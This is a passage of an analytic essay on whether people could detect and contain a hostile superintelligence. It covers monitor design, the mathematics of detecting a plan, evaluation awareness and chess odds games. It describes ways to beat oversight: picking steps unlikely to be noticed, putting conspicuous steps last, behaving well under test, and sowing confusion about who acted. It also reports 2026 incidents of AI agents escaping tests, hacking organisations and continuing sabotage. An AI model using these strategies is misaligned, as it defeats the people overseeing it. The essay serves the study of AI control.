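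Arbital proposes listing the acceptable actions and allowing nothing else. This rules out actions nobody thought of, which a list of bans would allow. The drawback is that it also prevents the agent from surprising people with good ideas.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the page's comments that he found the concern sensible but doubted that people would build such a system. He thought an AI that maximises a goal, with extra penalties for bad solutions, "looks totally doomed" anyway, so reasonable developers would choose other designs. The page's author replied that advanced AI systems would probably end up maximising something over a rich domain regardless. They seem to have disagreed mostly about what people would build. Christiano's reply is a good objection to the heroin story as a forecast, but it doesn't help people who face an agent that is already looking for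 a way round them, because they still can't list every path.

### A quiz about impossible feats

In 2024, Yudkowsky wrote a dialogue about how badly people judge what is possible. He drafted it for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and published it after the book came out. In the dialogue, two quiz show contestants, Soberskeptic and Oldhand, say what a superintelligence could do. Soberskeptic objects that nobody can know, so the host asks mostly about things that people or nature have already done.

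The first question is whether a superintelligence could work out a device's secret encryption key by filming its power light. Security researchers have already recovered a phone's key from footage of a power light that wasn't on the phone, though the phone had to use the key continuously for about an hour. Soberskeptic had said a superintelligence obviously couldn't do it, and Oldhand, who knows about computer security, had put the chance of success with a randomly chosen device at only 10%.

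The next question is whether anything could travel between the stars much faster than light, and Oldhand answers no for two reasons. First, the known laws of physics seem to forbid it. Second, the universe looks empty and the Sun is fairly young among the stars that could ever support life. If even one civilisation could travel that fast, it would have spread everywhere quickly, and we should expect to find ourselves around an even younger star. Several readers objected that this second argument depends on how common life is. If life almost never begins, the universe could look empty even if such travel were possible. The first reason is much stronger. Oldhand's answer makes clear that Yudkowsky doesn't think a superintelligence could do just anything. *The Power of Intelligence* also questions the common assumption that its power would be practically unbounded.

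The third question is whether a superintelligence inside a program could change a certain part of the computer's memory when programmers have correctly proved that the program will never write there. The proof covers all the software and the layout of the transistors, and assumes that the transistors behave in the usual way. In the dialogue, the answer is yes, although "no" looks safer here than for the earlier questions, because researchers have caused errors in parts of a computer's memory that their program never wrote to. Soberskeptic is astonished that a superintelligence has to obey physics but can break mathematics. It doesn't break mathematics, because the proof is still valid for the idealised computer it describes, but the real computer behaves differently.

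The host then asks whether stripping a computer down to its processor, memory and a minimal circuit board would stop a superintelligence inside it from communicating with the outside. The answer is again no. Researchers have sent data by radio from a computer with no network connection, though they needed a specially altered phone nearby to receive it.

The last physical question asks for the size of the smallest solar-powered factory that could copy itself from raw materials, and how long copying would take. Soberskeptic guesses ten metres across and a week or so. Oldhand says less than a thousandth of a millimetre and less than an hour. The host points out that a tree is a solar-powered factory that copies itself, and Oldhand adds that small algae are close to the size he gave and can copy themselves in around six hours. He bases the one-hour figure on theoretical designs. Algae show that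 very small self-copying factories are possible, but not that anyone could design a new kind to order, still less one that copies itself six times as fast. The dialogue ends with a question about persuasion, against which Soberskeptic's main defence is orneriness.

### How far the quiz supports the argument

The dialogue's stated aim is to break the habit of deciding that something is impossible because you can't immediately see how to do it, and it succeeds at that. Whether failing to see a way is good evidence that none exists depends on how likely you would have been to see one if it did.

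Suppose half of the feats that sound impossible really are impossible. A person who knows little about computers can't see how to do any of the impossible ones, but she also can't see how to do nine in ten of the possible ones. So when she can't see a way to do something, the probability that it's impossible rises only from 50% to about 53%. If a security researcher can see how to do eight in ten of the possible ones, then when he can't see a way, the probability rises to about 83%. When judging what a superintelligence could do, even the researcher may be closer to the first person's position. Nobody can measure how close, because nobody has a list of the things a superintelligence could do.

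But we can't use the quiz to estimate how many impossible-sounding feats are possible, because Yudkowsky chose the questions knowing the answers. Security researchers also have ideas that fail, and the quiz includes none of those, so treating it as a sample would give too high an estimate.

The researchers could also choose their equipment, repeat an experiment as often as they liked, and fail without consequences. An AI working secretly against people might have none of these advantages. Algae are the product of even longer trial and error, over billions of years of evolution.

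It is plausible that a superintelligence would need fewer experiments than people do, but the quiz isn't evidence for this, because nobody in it does anything without experiments. Oldhand himself admits that almost none of the show has been about what superintelligences could do.

There is now some evidence that AI systems, and not only human researchers, can find ways past human precautions. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes how AI agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet and, in July 2026, began hacking other companies. But the agents needed only a path that the company had missed, and that path may have been quite ordinary. These incidents are better evidence that developers leave paths open than that AI systems can use paths that experts would call impossible.

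Even if each feat is possible, a plan may need several of them. A plan with five steps, each with an independent 50% chance of working, has about a 3% chance of success. If a planner had three independent ways to attempt each step, each with a 50% chance, it would complete all five steps about 51% of the time. Successful plans would include about three failed attempts on average, and the calculation assumes that none of these failures alerts anyone.

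## If a plan cannot be predicted, can it still be noticed?

Both failed and successful attempts sometimes alert people. People can detect a plan without having predicted it, because they only need to recognise that something is wrong from what the agent has already done. The bank that rang the shopkeeper about an odd transfer hadn't predicted what her bookkeeper would do. It noticed that the payment looked wrong after he had made it.

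People who say "I would notice" are usually relying on the difference between predicting a plan and noticing it. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, responded to the idea that AI could cause human extinction by asking, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" and suggested they would then turn the computers off. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reply that this underestimates a superintelligence, which by definition would be far better than people at planning, persuasion and manipulation. They add that Schmidt has since said AI could be an existential risk, mainly because people might misuse it.

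Their reply is a good reason to expect a superintelligence to be skilled at hiding things, but it doesn't show how much that skill would achieve. Depending on what people can check, hiding a plan may be like noughts and crosses, where extra skill gains nothing, or more like chess, where it helps.

### Checking can be easier than finding

The Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to settle since 1939, is about polynomial maps. These are rules that move each point to another using only addition and multiplication of its coordinates. One such map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Subtracting the square of the second coordinate from the first undoes this map. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or squeezes space near each point, and for this map it is 1 everywhere. According to the conjecture, whenever a polynomial map's determinant is the same non-zero number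 everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it.

By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. A person can check such a counterexample by calculating the map's Jacobian determinant to confirm that it is constant, then putting in two different points to confirm that they land in the same place. If they do, the map cannot be undone, because the landing place doesn't determine which point was put in. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

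Mathematicians failed for generations to find this map, so they couldn't have predicted it, but they could check it almost immediately. The copying argument about Deep Blue therefore doesn't apply to checking, because people can verify a counterexample without being able to find one.

People can even check a result before they understand it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, discusses 372 AI-generated papers that OpenAI released in October, one of which gives a slightly faster method for the Fourier transform, a very widely used calculation. He expects mathematicians to do many new things with the ideas if and when they understand them. In the meantime, a program called a proof checker can confirm that a proof is sound by checking that each line follows from earlier ones by agreed rules, which doesn't require understanding why the author took that route.

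### When the author wants the check to fail

Mathematics is unusual in having a check that everyone accepts. Suppose the bookkeeper advises his employer to move her savings into a certain fund. If she asks three accountants whether the advice is sensible, they may disagree, and none of them will know for ten years who was right. She could easily notice the advice without realising that it was bad. Strong cognitive uncontainability makes the difficulty worse, because people could read the entire plan without recognising that it would work.

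Mathematicians also had help from the counterexample's author, who wanted readers to be able to confirm it and gave them everything they needed. They only had to check one pair of points to confirm that the map breaks the rule. An auditor examining a thief's accounts gets no such help, because the thief hopes the accounts will pass. To confirm that they contain no theft, she has to rule out every way of stealing, without a short list of places to look. She is back to finding the flaw herself, which is harder than checking one she has been shown, and a more capable opponent has the advantage there.

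Employers can partly solve this by making the employee show, in a form they can check, that nothing is wrong. The shopkeeper can insist on a receipt for every payment and treat any payment without one as theft until the bookkeeper explains it, so she no longer has to find the flaw herself. She can also count the money, since even an ingenious theft leaves less in the account than there should be. She can detect the shortfall without knowing how he caused it.

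Receipts can be false, and counting only works for things the shopkeeper knows to count. She might check the till every night and find nothing missing while the bookkeeper copies her customer list.

### Is there a check that works on every program?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that checking an AI for harm is impossible in principle. Their proof builds on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or will run for ever. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no single procedure can answer this correctly for every program and every input. The argument about harm then goes like this:

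1. Suppose there were a procedure that could say, for every program and input, whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program that is sealed off from the world, so that it can't hurt anyone while it runs.
3. Write a new program that runs the sealed one and, if that ever stops, does something harmful.
4. The new program harms people if the sealed program stops, and otherwise it doesn't.
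5. The procedure could therefore tell us whether any program stops, which Turing and Church proved impossible. So there is no such procedure.

The proof is correct, but it shows only that no procedure can check every program. People may still be able to check a particular one. Similarly, no procedure settles the halting problem for all programs, yet anyone can see that a program that prints a greeting and then ends will stop.

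Alfonseca and colleagues discuss a case that illustrates this, the search for "busy beavers". These are very simple programs that write as many marks as possible before stopping. No general method can identify them. For programs with five internal states, the record-holder at the time stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others behaved so irregularly that nobody had proved they would run for ever. A volunteer project, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the remaining cases by 2024 with a computer-checked proof. The theorem never ruled this out, because the project only needed arguments that worked for those programs. Six-state programs are much harder, and people may never settle all of them.

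The theorem also depends on the paper's definition of containment, which requires a strategy to stop a program when there is reason to predict that it will harm people *and to allow it otherwise*. The second requirement is very demanding. A cautious inspector could limit herself to two answers, "I have proved this safe" and "I don't know", and refuse to run anything in the second group. She could be right every time she says "safe" without contradicting the theorem. She would turn away many harmless programs, but also any program that a hostile author had designed so that its safety could not be settled.

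Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. Formal verification is a way to prove things about programs, but it works only for restricted kinds of program and input, such as those in train scheduling. A superintelligence would take in the state of the whole world, and they think restricting it enough to verify it would make it useless for problems such as epidemics and climate change. This is a much better objection than the theorem, but it's a practical one, about how much usefulness people would have to give up for how much certainty. That trade could be worthwhile for some uses and not for others.

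The theorem also applies to software that nobody worries about. As the paper points out, people already run billions of programs without any formal guarantee that they are safe. Because the theorem covers a superintelligence and a phone's alarm clock alike, it can't explain why one would be more dangerous than the other. A modern AI system is hard to check because it is large, it has no readable design and harm is difficult to define. These problems would remain even if the halting problem had a solution.

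### The chance of noticing a long plan

Without a proof of safety, people have to rely on noticing. A plan with many steps gives them many chances. If each step has a probability p of being noticed, and the steps are independent, the chance that somebody notices at least one of n steps is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a plan has twenty steps, each with an independent 5% chance of being discovered, the chance that at least one is discovered is 64%. Three independent watchers, each with the same 5% chance of discovering each step, would raise the figure to 95%.

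This helps explain why large conspiracies among people tend to fail, but it treats the agent as if it picks steps without considering who is watching. A capable planner would prefer steps that are unlikely to be noticed. If it can find twenty with a 0.5% chance each, the total chance of discovery falls to about 10%. The planner could take more than 130 such steps before that chance reached one half, compared with 14 steps at 5% each.

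Independence matters even more. Suppose all twenty steps exploit the same blind spot, so that a watcher who misses one will miss them all. If she has a 5% chance of noticing the first step, her chance of noticing any of them is also 5%, however many steps there are. A mixture falls in between. If there is an even chance that the watcher is blind to the whole method, and otherwise an independent 10% chance of noticing each step, the average chance per step is still 5%, but the chance of noticing at least one is 44%.

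Adding watchers helps only if they have different blind spots. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) writes that courts, legislatures and regulators can act as separate checks on a central bank because all of them can more or less understand what it does. Rost argues that if an agent were so capable that none of them could understand what it did, these checks would start to fail together, because they all depend on the same ability to oversee it.

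Rost describes monitoring as requiring roughly comparable minds on both sides. That seems right for judging reasons, but less so for judging results. The shopkeeper can't follow her bookkeeper's reasoning, but she can count her money, and if she watches the balance, she doesn't need to understand the bookkeeper's methods.

People are more likely to notice a plan if the agent misjudges which steps will attract attention. Which steps do so depends on who is watching, what they find odd and what mood they are in. Suppose an agent plans twenty steps and believes each has a 0.5% chance of being noticed, which puts the chance that at least one is noticed at about 10%. If it is right about nineteen of them but the last has a 50% chance, that overall chance rises to about 55%.

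The other helps the agent, because people may notice the plan too late to stop it. If nobody could stop it after the fifteenth step, only detection in the first fifteen steps would help. With a 5% chance of detection at each step, the chance of noticing in time drops from 64% to 54%. A planner that could choose the order would put its most noticeable steps last.

### False alarms

To notice something, people have to pick it out from many harmless things that look similar. Suppose a monitor flags 99% of bad acts and clears 99% of innocent ones, and one act in 100,000 is bad. Among ten million acts, 100 will be bad, and the monitor will flag 99 of them. It will also flag 1% of the innocent acts, or about 100,000, so only about one alarm in 1,000 will be real.

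A monitor this good misses almost nothing, but the people who answer its alarms may get so many false ones that they stop taking them seriously long before a real one comes. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce the false alarms, but it would also miss more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, faced this trade-off when it built a monitor to catch models cheating in its tests. AISI adjusted the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, so it treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

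A second check on each alarm helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to the first monitor's. If it is also 99% accurate, about one in eleven of the alarms that both checks confirm will be real. A third check of the same kind raises that to about nine in ten, and the three together still catch 97 of the 100 bad acts. If the checks all make the same mistakes, the second and third add nothing.

People can also look at patterns instead of single acts. If an honest agent takes twenty actions, the chance that it will set off this monitor five or more times is less than two in a million, while an agent whose twenty actions are all bad will do so almost every time. The steps of a long plan are therefore much easier to notice together than separately, provided that people can tell they belong together. However, real false alarms tend to cluster, since an honest agent doing an unusual job may look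 suspicious all day.

### How the 2026 incidents came to light

Several developers and testers discovered in 2026 that AI agents had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-out on 21 July. Their targets included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents' preparations became public only four weeks later, when Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that the agents had been communicating and collaborating with each other before the attack.

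In response to OpenAI's incident, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs for similar cases among its own models, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

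A fourth case, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first review used an AI-run search, for speed, and missed the batch of transcripts containing the incident. Staff came across the batch in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

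Anthropic next widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A simple scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Reading the flagged transcripts at five minutes each would have taken people about 400 working years. Using Claude made the search possible, but it also meant that a Claude model was checking other Claude models, which might share its blind spots.

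The four incidents had a common cause. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that the same outside partner had built all four tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the real internet. The precautions in each test therefore looked separate but failed together, as in the calculation with one blind spot.

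Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases. Proponents can fairly point out that if break-ins nobody tried to hide could go unnoticed for months, hidden ones might last much longer. But without concealment, the incidents also don't show an AI outwitting a monitor. Nobody was looking, and the records were there when people checked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to weak operational security and to models that reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Better security would remove some of these problems whether or not the models became more capable.

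In a separate case, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. AISI paused its riskiest security tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by October the institute had tightened internet access and begun to monitor tests as they ran. People noticed the problem more quickly in another AISI test, in which a model given an accidentally impossible task tried to get into the institute's own testing systems. AISI reports that the attempt set off a security alert and did no damage.

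Developers can report only the incidents they found, so these cases can't be used to estimate what share of incidents people notice. Jordan Taylor, giving a personal view rather than AISI's, thinks people can usually catch today's systems when they deliberately misbehave, but warns that this may be "easy-mode" compared with what is to come. Research on supervising more capable systems gives some support to both his assessment and his warning, since weaker supervisors can oversee stronger models only partially, as Rost notes.

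### Good behaviour under test

An AI that waited until nobody could stop it would leave no incidents to find beforehand. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn, and it is a reason to distrust good behaviour as evidence. If the shopkeeper's bookkeeper knows the auditor comes on the first Monday of each month, the books will be in order that day whether he is honest or a thief who can plan ahead. The shopkeeper therefore learns very little from the audit about his honesty, although it would catch a careless thief.

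The same reasoning applies to an AI system, even if it isn't malicious. If it has a goal its developers would object to, knows they would change or stop it if they found out, and can tell when they are checking, it has a reason to behave well until the checks no longer matter. AI researchers call a related idea "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to have the right goals during evaluation but pursues different ones in use. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model that can deceive and recognise tests may try to look harmless until deployment.

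Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new system has dangerous goals, and that a system without them always passes the test. If a dangerous system fails the test 80% of the time, a pass reduces the 10% to about 2%, which is valuable reassurance. If a dangerous system usually recognises the test and fails only 5% of the time, a pass reduces the 10% to about 9.5%, so the developers have learned almost nothing.

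Failing a test remains strong evidence in both cases. If a system misbehaves when it thinks people are watching, good behaviour doesn't cancel that out. Tests that models can recognise are therefore still worth running because they catch careless or weak systems, but passing them is less reassuring. The philosopher John Danaher objects that if good behaviour never counts in an AI's favour, it is hard to see what could.

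O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that research by OpenAI, Anthropic and Apollo Research has shown that leading models can tell tests from real use with high reliability, and that some reason about how to respond strategically. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. Counts based on what models write may be too low, because *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes an earlier Mythos model that behaved as if it recognised a test without saying so in its written reasoning.

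The 96% figure is how often the model suspected a test when there was one. To interpret it, we also need to know how often the model suspected a test in real use. A model that suspected a test in 96% of real conversations as well could not tell the two apart. But if the figure for real use were, say, 5%, the model's suspicions would be a good guide to when people were testing it. A model with something to hide could use them, though suspecting a test doesn't mean that a model will behave differently because of it.

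A model can mistake a test for a real situation, or a real situation for a test. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation, but it was acting on real systems. A model that wrongly thinks it is in a test may do real damage, and may also reveal how it behaves when it thinks nothing is at stake. People watching for a treacherous turn would learn most from how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is watching, and mistakes of either kind sometimes leave a record of this.

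There is also reassuring evidence, though it is weaker if models can tell they are being tested. In one round of testing, AISI found no case in which a model sabotaged research without prompting. When it tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way, Claude Opus 4.7 never did, while Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time. AISI names models' growing awareness of being tested as a limitation. The Mythos Preview result suggests that the tests can still catch some bad behaviour, because a model that recognised every test and wanted to look good would presumably never have continued the sabotage. Opus 4.7's result could mean either that it would not continue sabotage or that it recognised the tests and wanted to look good.

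*Personal Statement on AI Risk*, published by the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam on 14 September 2026, takes the argument about tests much further. Selsam was an early developer of Lean, a widely used proof checker that works whatever a proof's author intends. He argues that models are becoming so aware of their situation that future experiments "will tell us almost nothing new" about how they would behave if people couldn't constrain them. He expects models to seem better and better behaved, and thinks they may already have reached the highest level of capability at which such evidence deserves any trust.

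Selsam's "almost nothing" seems too strong. Tests can still reveal problems, and he relies on evidence of problems himself. He treats the July attacks as striking evidence that models develop goals nobody intended, and says that even someone who knew every security mistake beforehand wouldn't have predicted that agents would sacrifice themselves for the group. People learned this by studying what the agents did outside a test, and records of real use will keep providing such evidence. His claim is more convincing for reassuring test results, where the calculation above supports it.

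How much people can see also depends on developers' choices. *'Runaway Industrialization' Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns* (Wright, 2026) mentions a report that OpenAI had been testing a technique that would make it harder for researchers to follow how its models reach decisions. If developers give up a way of monitoring their models because the alternative performs better, concealment becomes easier even if the models get no better at it.

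### Knowing who is acting

Even when people notice that something is wrong, they may not know who is responsible. Paul Christiano discussed this problem in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his view that an AI working against a company or government could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other. If a government then took dramatic steps to shut the AI down, the AI could create confusion about what was happening. An ordinary person couldn't tell whether the cause was the AI itself or a government or technology company abusing AI.

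Schmidt's reply goes straight from noticing to switching off, but in Christiano's scenario a dispute comes between the two. Suppose the shopkeeper finds money missing, and the bookkeeper tells her that her son took it and tells the son that she is losing her memory. She has noticed the theft, yet she may spend a month quarrelling with the wrong person. The bookkeeper only needs to keep the family from agreeing that he is guilty, even if he convinces nobody of his innocence.

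Christiano was describing a possibility, and nothing in the 2026 incidents resembles it. In those incidents, the developers could identify the agents responsible because the companies had kept transcripts of the tests in which the agents ran. Identifying an AI would be much harder if it ran on computers whose owners didn't know about it or didn't want to say. It would also be harder if several governments and companies were using similar systems, since each would have a reason to blame the others.

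People can sometimes act before they know who is responsible. The shopkeeper could freeze the account while she worked out who was emptying it, though she couldn't pay her suppliers in the meantime. A government that shut down large computers as a precaution would cause far more disruption, and everyone who relied on them would have a reason to argue that the culprit was somebody else.

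## How large a handicap can superior skill overcome?

If people discovered a hostile AI early, they would have nearly all the soldiers, money and power stations, while the AI would have its skill and perhaps some stolen computing time. Whether they could stop it would depend partly on how far its skill could make up for its lack of resources.

Chess players can measure how large a handicap skill can overcome by playing *odds games*, in which the stronger side starts without one or more pieces. If the two players score equally over many games, the handicap offsets the difference in their skill.

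### An extra queen

*What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, used odds games to argue that superintelligence isn't omnipotence. ("ANI" is artificial narrow intelligence, such as a chess program.) It estimated that losing a pawn lowers a player's effective rating by about 200 points. Losing the queen should then lower it by about 2000, taking AlphaZero from 3500 to about 1500. A grandmaster rated 2500 should "reliably crush" it, scoring all but about three points in a thousand games.

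In 2023, an amateur rated around 1100 tried something similar against Stockfish. Based on their ratings, the amateur had about one chance in 1.3 million of winning on equal terms. With Stockfish missing its queen, the amateur won nine games out of ten, mostly by avoiding gross blunders and exchanging pieces at every opportunity. With Stockfish missing two bishops, the amateur won about half. A missing rook helped much less, because a rook does little in the opening. The amateur lost about 20 of those games before getting a draw, and played about 30 more before getting a win.

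The amateur concluded that there is always some handicap skill can't overcome. But the write-up suggested that a grandmaster might be better than Stockfish at giving odds, because a grandmaster could choose traps that a particular opponent was likely to fall into. Nobody had yet built a strong engine that did this well.

### Leela without a piece

At that time, giving up even a knight was a large handicap for an engine playing a grandmaster. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, Smerdon describes his comfortable win in a match against the engine Komodo, which played without a knight. Komodo won only one game, which was the first official victory by an engine over a grandmaster at knight odds and a moderately fast time limit. Over three such matches against grandmasters, its successor Komodo Dragon won three games, drew eight and lost ten.

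Volunteers then retrained Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's design, to play with missing pieces. Marcogio9 (2024) reports in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* on an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes for each player plus 10 seconds a move. Playing without a knight, Leela won 14 games, drew two and lost two.

Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best chess players, lost 14–2 to the chess engine Leela in blitz games, where each player has only a few minutes, even though Leela started without a knight. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Nakamura expected to do much better with an extra rook, but lost that match too, by 9.5 to 4.5. He drew a match of even faster games in which Leela started without a queen.

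People make more mistakes when they have to hurry, so a match in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 was a better test. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and wins and draws earned prize money. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela won 18, drew eight and lost five of the 31 games it played without a rook, against opponents with an average rating of 2166. That is roughly how a player rated 2320 would do with all the pieces. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. Most of its opponents were aged 12 to 23 and probably better than their ratings, so the result may understate its strength.

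In early 2026, the project tried a larger handicap, with Leela giving up its queen in return for only a knight. The first titled player to beat it over 30 consecutive blitz games would win $300. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, at three minutes each. The organisers then allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters and nine international masters (the title below grandmaster) tried, but only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong came out ahead, by 20 to 14. The next best score was 25 to 32.

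Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs these versions of Leela on his home computers, has estimated how strong a person must be to score 50% against them. The estimates below date from January 2025 to March 2026, and Leela improved during that time. Some use ratings from FIDE, the international chess federation, and others use those from the website Lichess, which are much higher.

| Leela's handicap | Time for each player | Rating needed to break even |
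|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1 minute | about 3350 (Lichess, one-minute games) |
| Queen | 5 minutes + 3 seconds a move | about 2550 (Lichess blitz) |
| Queen for a knight | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | about 2580 (FIDE blitz) |
| Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | about 2900 (FIDE) |
| Rook | 45 minutes + 30 seconds a move | about 2500 (FIDE) |
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | about 2400 (FIDE) |
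| Knight | 5 minutes + 3 seconds a move | about 3200 (Lichess blitz) |
| Knight | 45 minutes + 30 seconds a move | about 2700 (FIDE) |
| Knight | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | about 2600 (FIDE) |

The forum essay's prediction was wrong for fast games. Jaan Ehlvest, a grandmaster rated 2532 who was once fifth in the world, lost 3–1 to Leela in three-minute games that it played without its queen. The prediction is probably still right for slow games. A player rated 2400 should break even against Leela without a rook, and Kaufman thinks a queen is worth about twice as much as a rook at the start of the game. But the calculation behind the prediction greatly overestimated the effect of missing pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) estimates that each further point of material the retrained engine gives up, roughly a pawn's worth, lowers its rating against people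 by about 70 points, not 200.

### Playing for the opponent's mistakes

Leela improved mostly by learning to play against people, and much less by getting better at ordinary chess. An ordinary engine assumes that its opponent will find the best reply. When it plays without a queen, that assumption makes nearly every move look lost, so it has little basis for preferring a move that sets its opponent a hard problem.

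*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) replaced that assumption. The engine first searches briefly on the opponent's behalf to forecast roughly how often the opponent will choose each reply, including the bad ones. It then freezes this forecast and keeps searching for the moves that do best against it. A stronger player can gain a lot from this kind of forecast about a weaker one, although it didn't help the observer in the Deep Blue example win against a stronger player.

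Joshi tested both methods against a fixed opponent, with Leela playing without its queen. With ordinary search, Leela won 35% of its games when it examined 800 positions per move, but only 25% when it examined 20,000. The longer search found the reply that defeated each trick, so Leela didn't play the trick, even though the opponent might have missed that reply. With the frozen forecast, Leela won 58% at 800 positions and 82% at 20,000. It also gained about 150 rating points against people online.

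Ordinary Leela networks played badly with several pieces missing, and without bishops they seemed to play as if the bishops were still there. Kolby McGowan, one of the developers, explains in Kaufman's thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* how they trained new networks to fix this. A Leela network plays a piece down against a network that imitates human players, and each always plays the same colour. The new network learns from these games how to play odds chess for one side and how people tend to play for the other. Each version needed between 100,000 and 500,000 games, even though the developers started from an already very strong network.

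Leela also avoids exchanging pieces. If a player has eight units of material against nine and each side loses four, the player is left with four against five, and the opponent's advantage has grown from an eighth to a quarter. Kaufman thinks avoiding even exchanges is right against any opponent, including another engine. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows Leela retreating a knight to a worse square to avoid an exchange, and choosing strange pawn structures that few people have experience with.

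A player who starts a rook ahead should win with perfect play, so Leela needs its opponent to make mistakes, but they can be small. In Jerusalem, nobody beat Leela at rook odds with an accuracy score below 97%, as judged by Stockfish, and some players lost with 90–92%. Leela would gradually reduce its disadvantage until one serious error by its opponent made the game close, and then usually win through the opponent's further small errors.

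### What helps the person

The biggest help to the human players is more time to think. At rook odds, Leela's performance rating was about 2900 against leading grandmasters in blitz, but only about 2320 in the slow games in Jerusalem. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a knight-odds match with the grandmaster Awonder Liang. Liang lost six and drew four of the games at three minutes plus two seconds a move, but in the slower games he won one, drew three and lost none.

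Joel Benjamin then played eight slow games against Leela, which started each game without a knight. He won two, lost one and drew five, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). The same thread reports that Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world and much stronger than Benjamin, lost 8.5–0.5 to Leela in blitz at the same handicap.

*Queen for Knight challenge* (Whittington, 2026) objected that such fast games prove nothing because it's too easy to make silly mistakes in them. Kaufman accepted that Leela's performance would be several hundred points lower at long time limits. He compared a strong grandmaster playing blitz to an ordinary player rated 2200 with half an hour. On that view, the blitz results still show how far skill can make up for fewer resources, but against weaker human play than the opponents' names suggest.

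Exchanging pieces also helps the human, because it leaves Leela with fewer ways to cause trouble. Someone who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess in their life beat Leela, playing without its bishops and knights, after about nine attempts. By the end, Leela had so few possible moves that the player could check each one for danger.

A third thing that helps the weaker player is practice against the same engine. *How I Managed to Finally Beat LeelaKnightOdds With Black* describes how a candidate master played almost a thousand games against Leela, which started each game without a knight. The player scored barely 1%, but resigned most of the games in the first few moves to get a particular opening. Leela kept playing the same plan in one endgame, so the player could improve a move or two each time and eventually won. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes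 another win by the same player a few weeks later, with an opening that people had been analysing since the 18th century. Leela played into it even though it was risky without a knight.

Opponents can learn to exploit Leela because it plays for particular mistakes, and may choose a move that is bad if the mistake doesn't come. Similarly, someone who always throws paper beats an opponent who always throws rock, but loses to anyone who notices and switches to scissors. Xiong also lost on his first day, and said that earlier games against Leela without its queen had helped him.

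Statistics from casual online games are less reliable than these matches. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that they overstate Leela's strength, because people who start winning consistently stop or move on to a smaller handicap for Leela, while people who keep losing carry on. Leela also moves fast, and people tend to copy its pace.

### When the weaker side finds the blind spot

People have also beaten superhuman programs without a handicap. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It learned to lead KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which KataGo then failed to defend. The attack worked even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move. A Go expert on the research team learned to use the attack without a computer's help and convincingly beat several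 superhuman programs.

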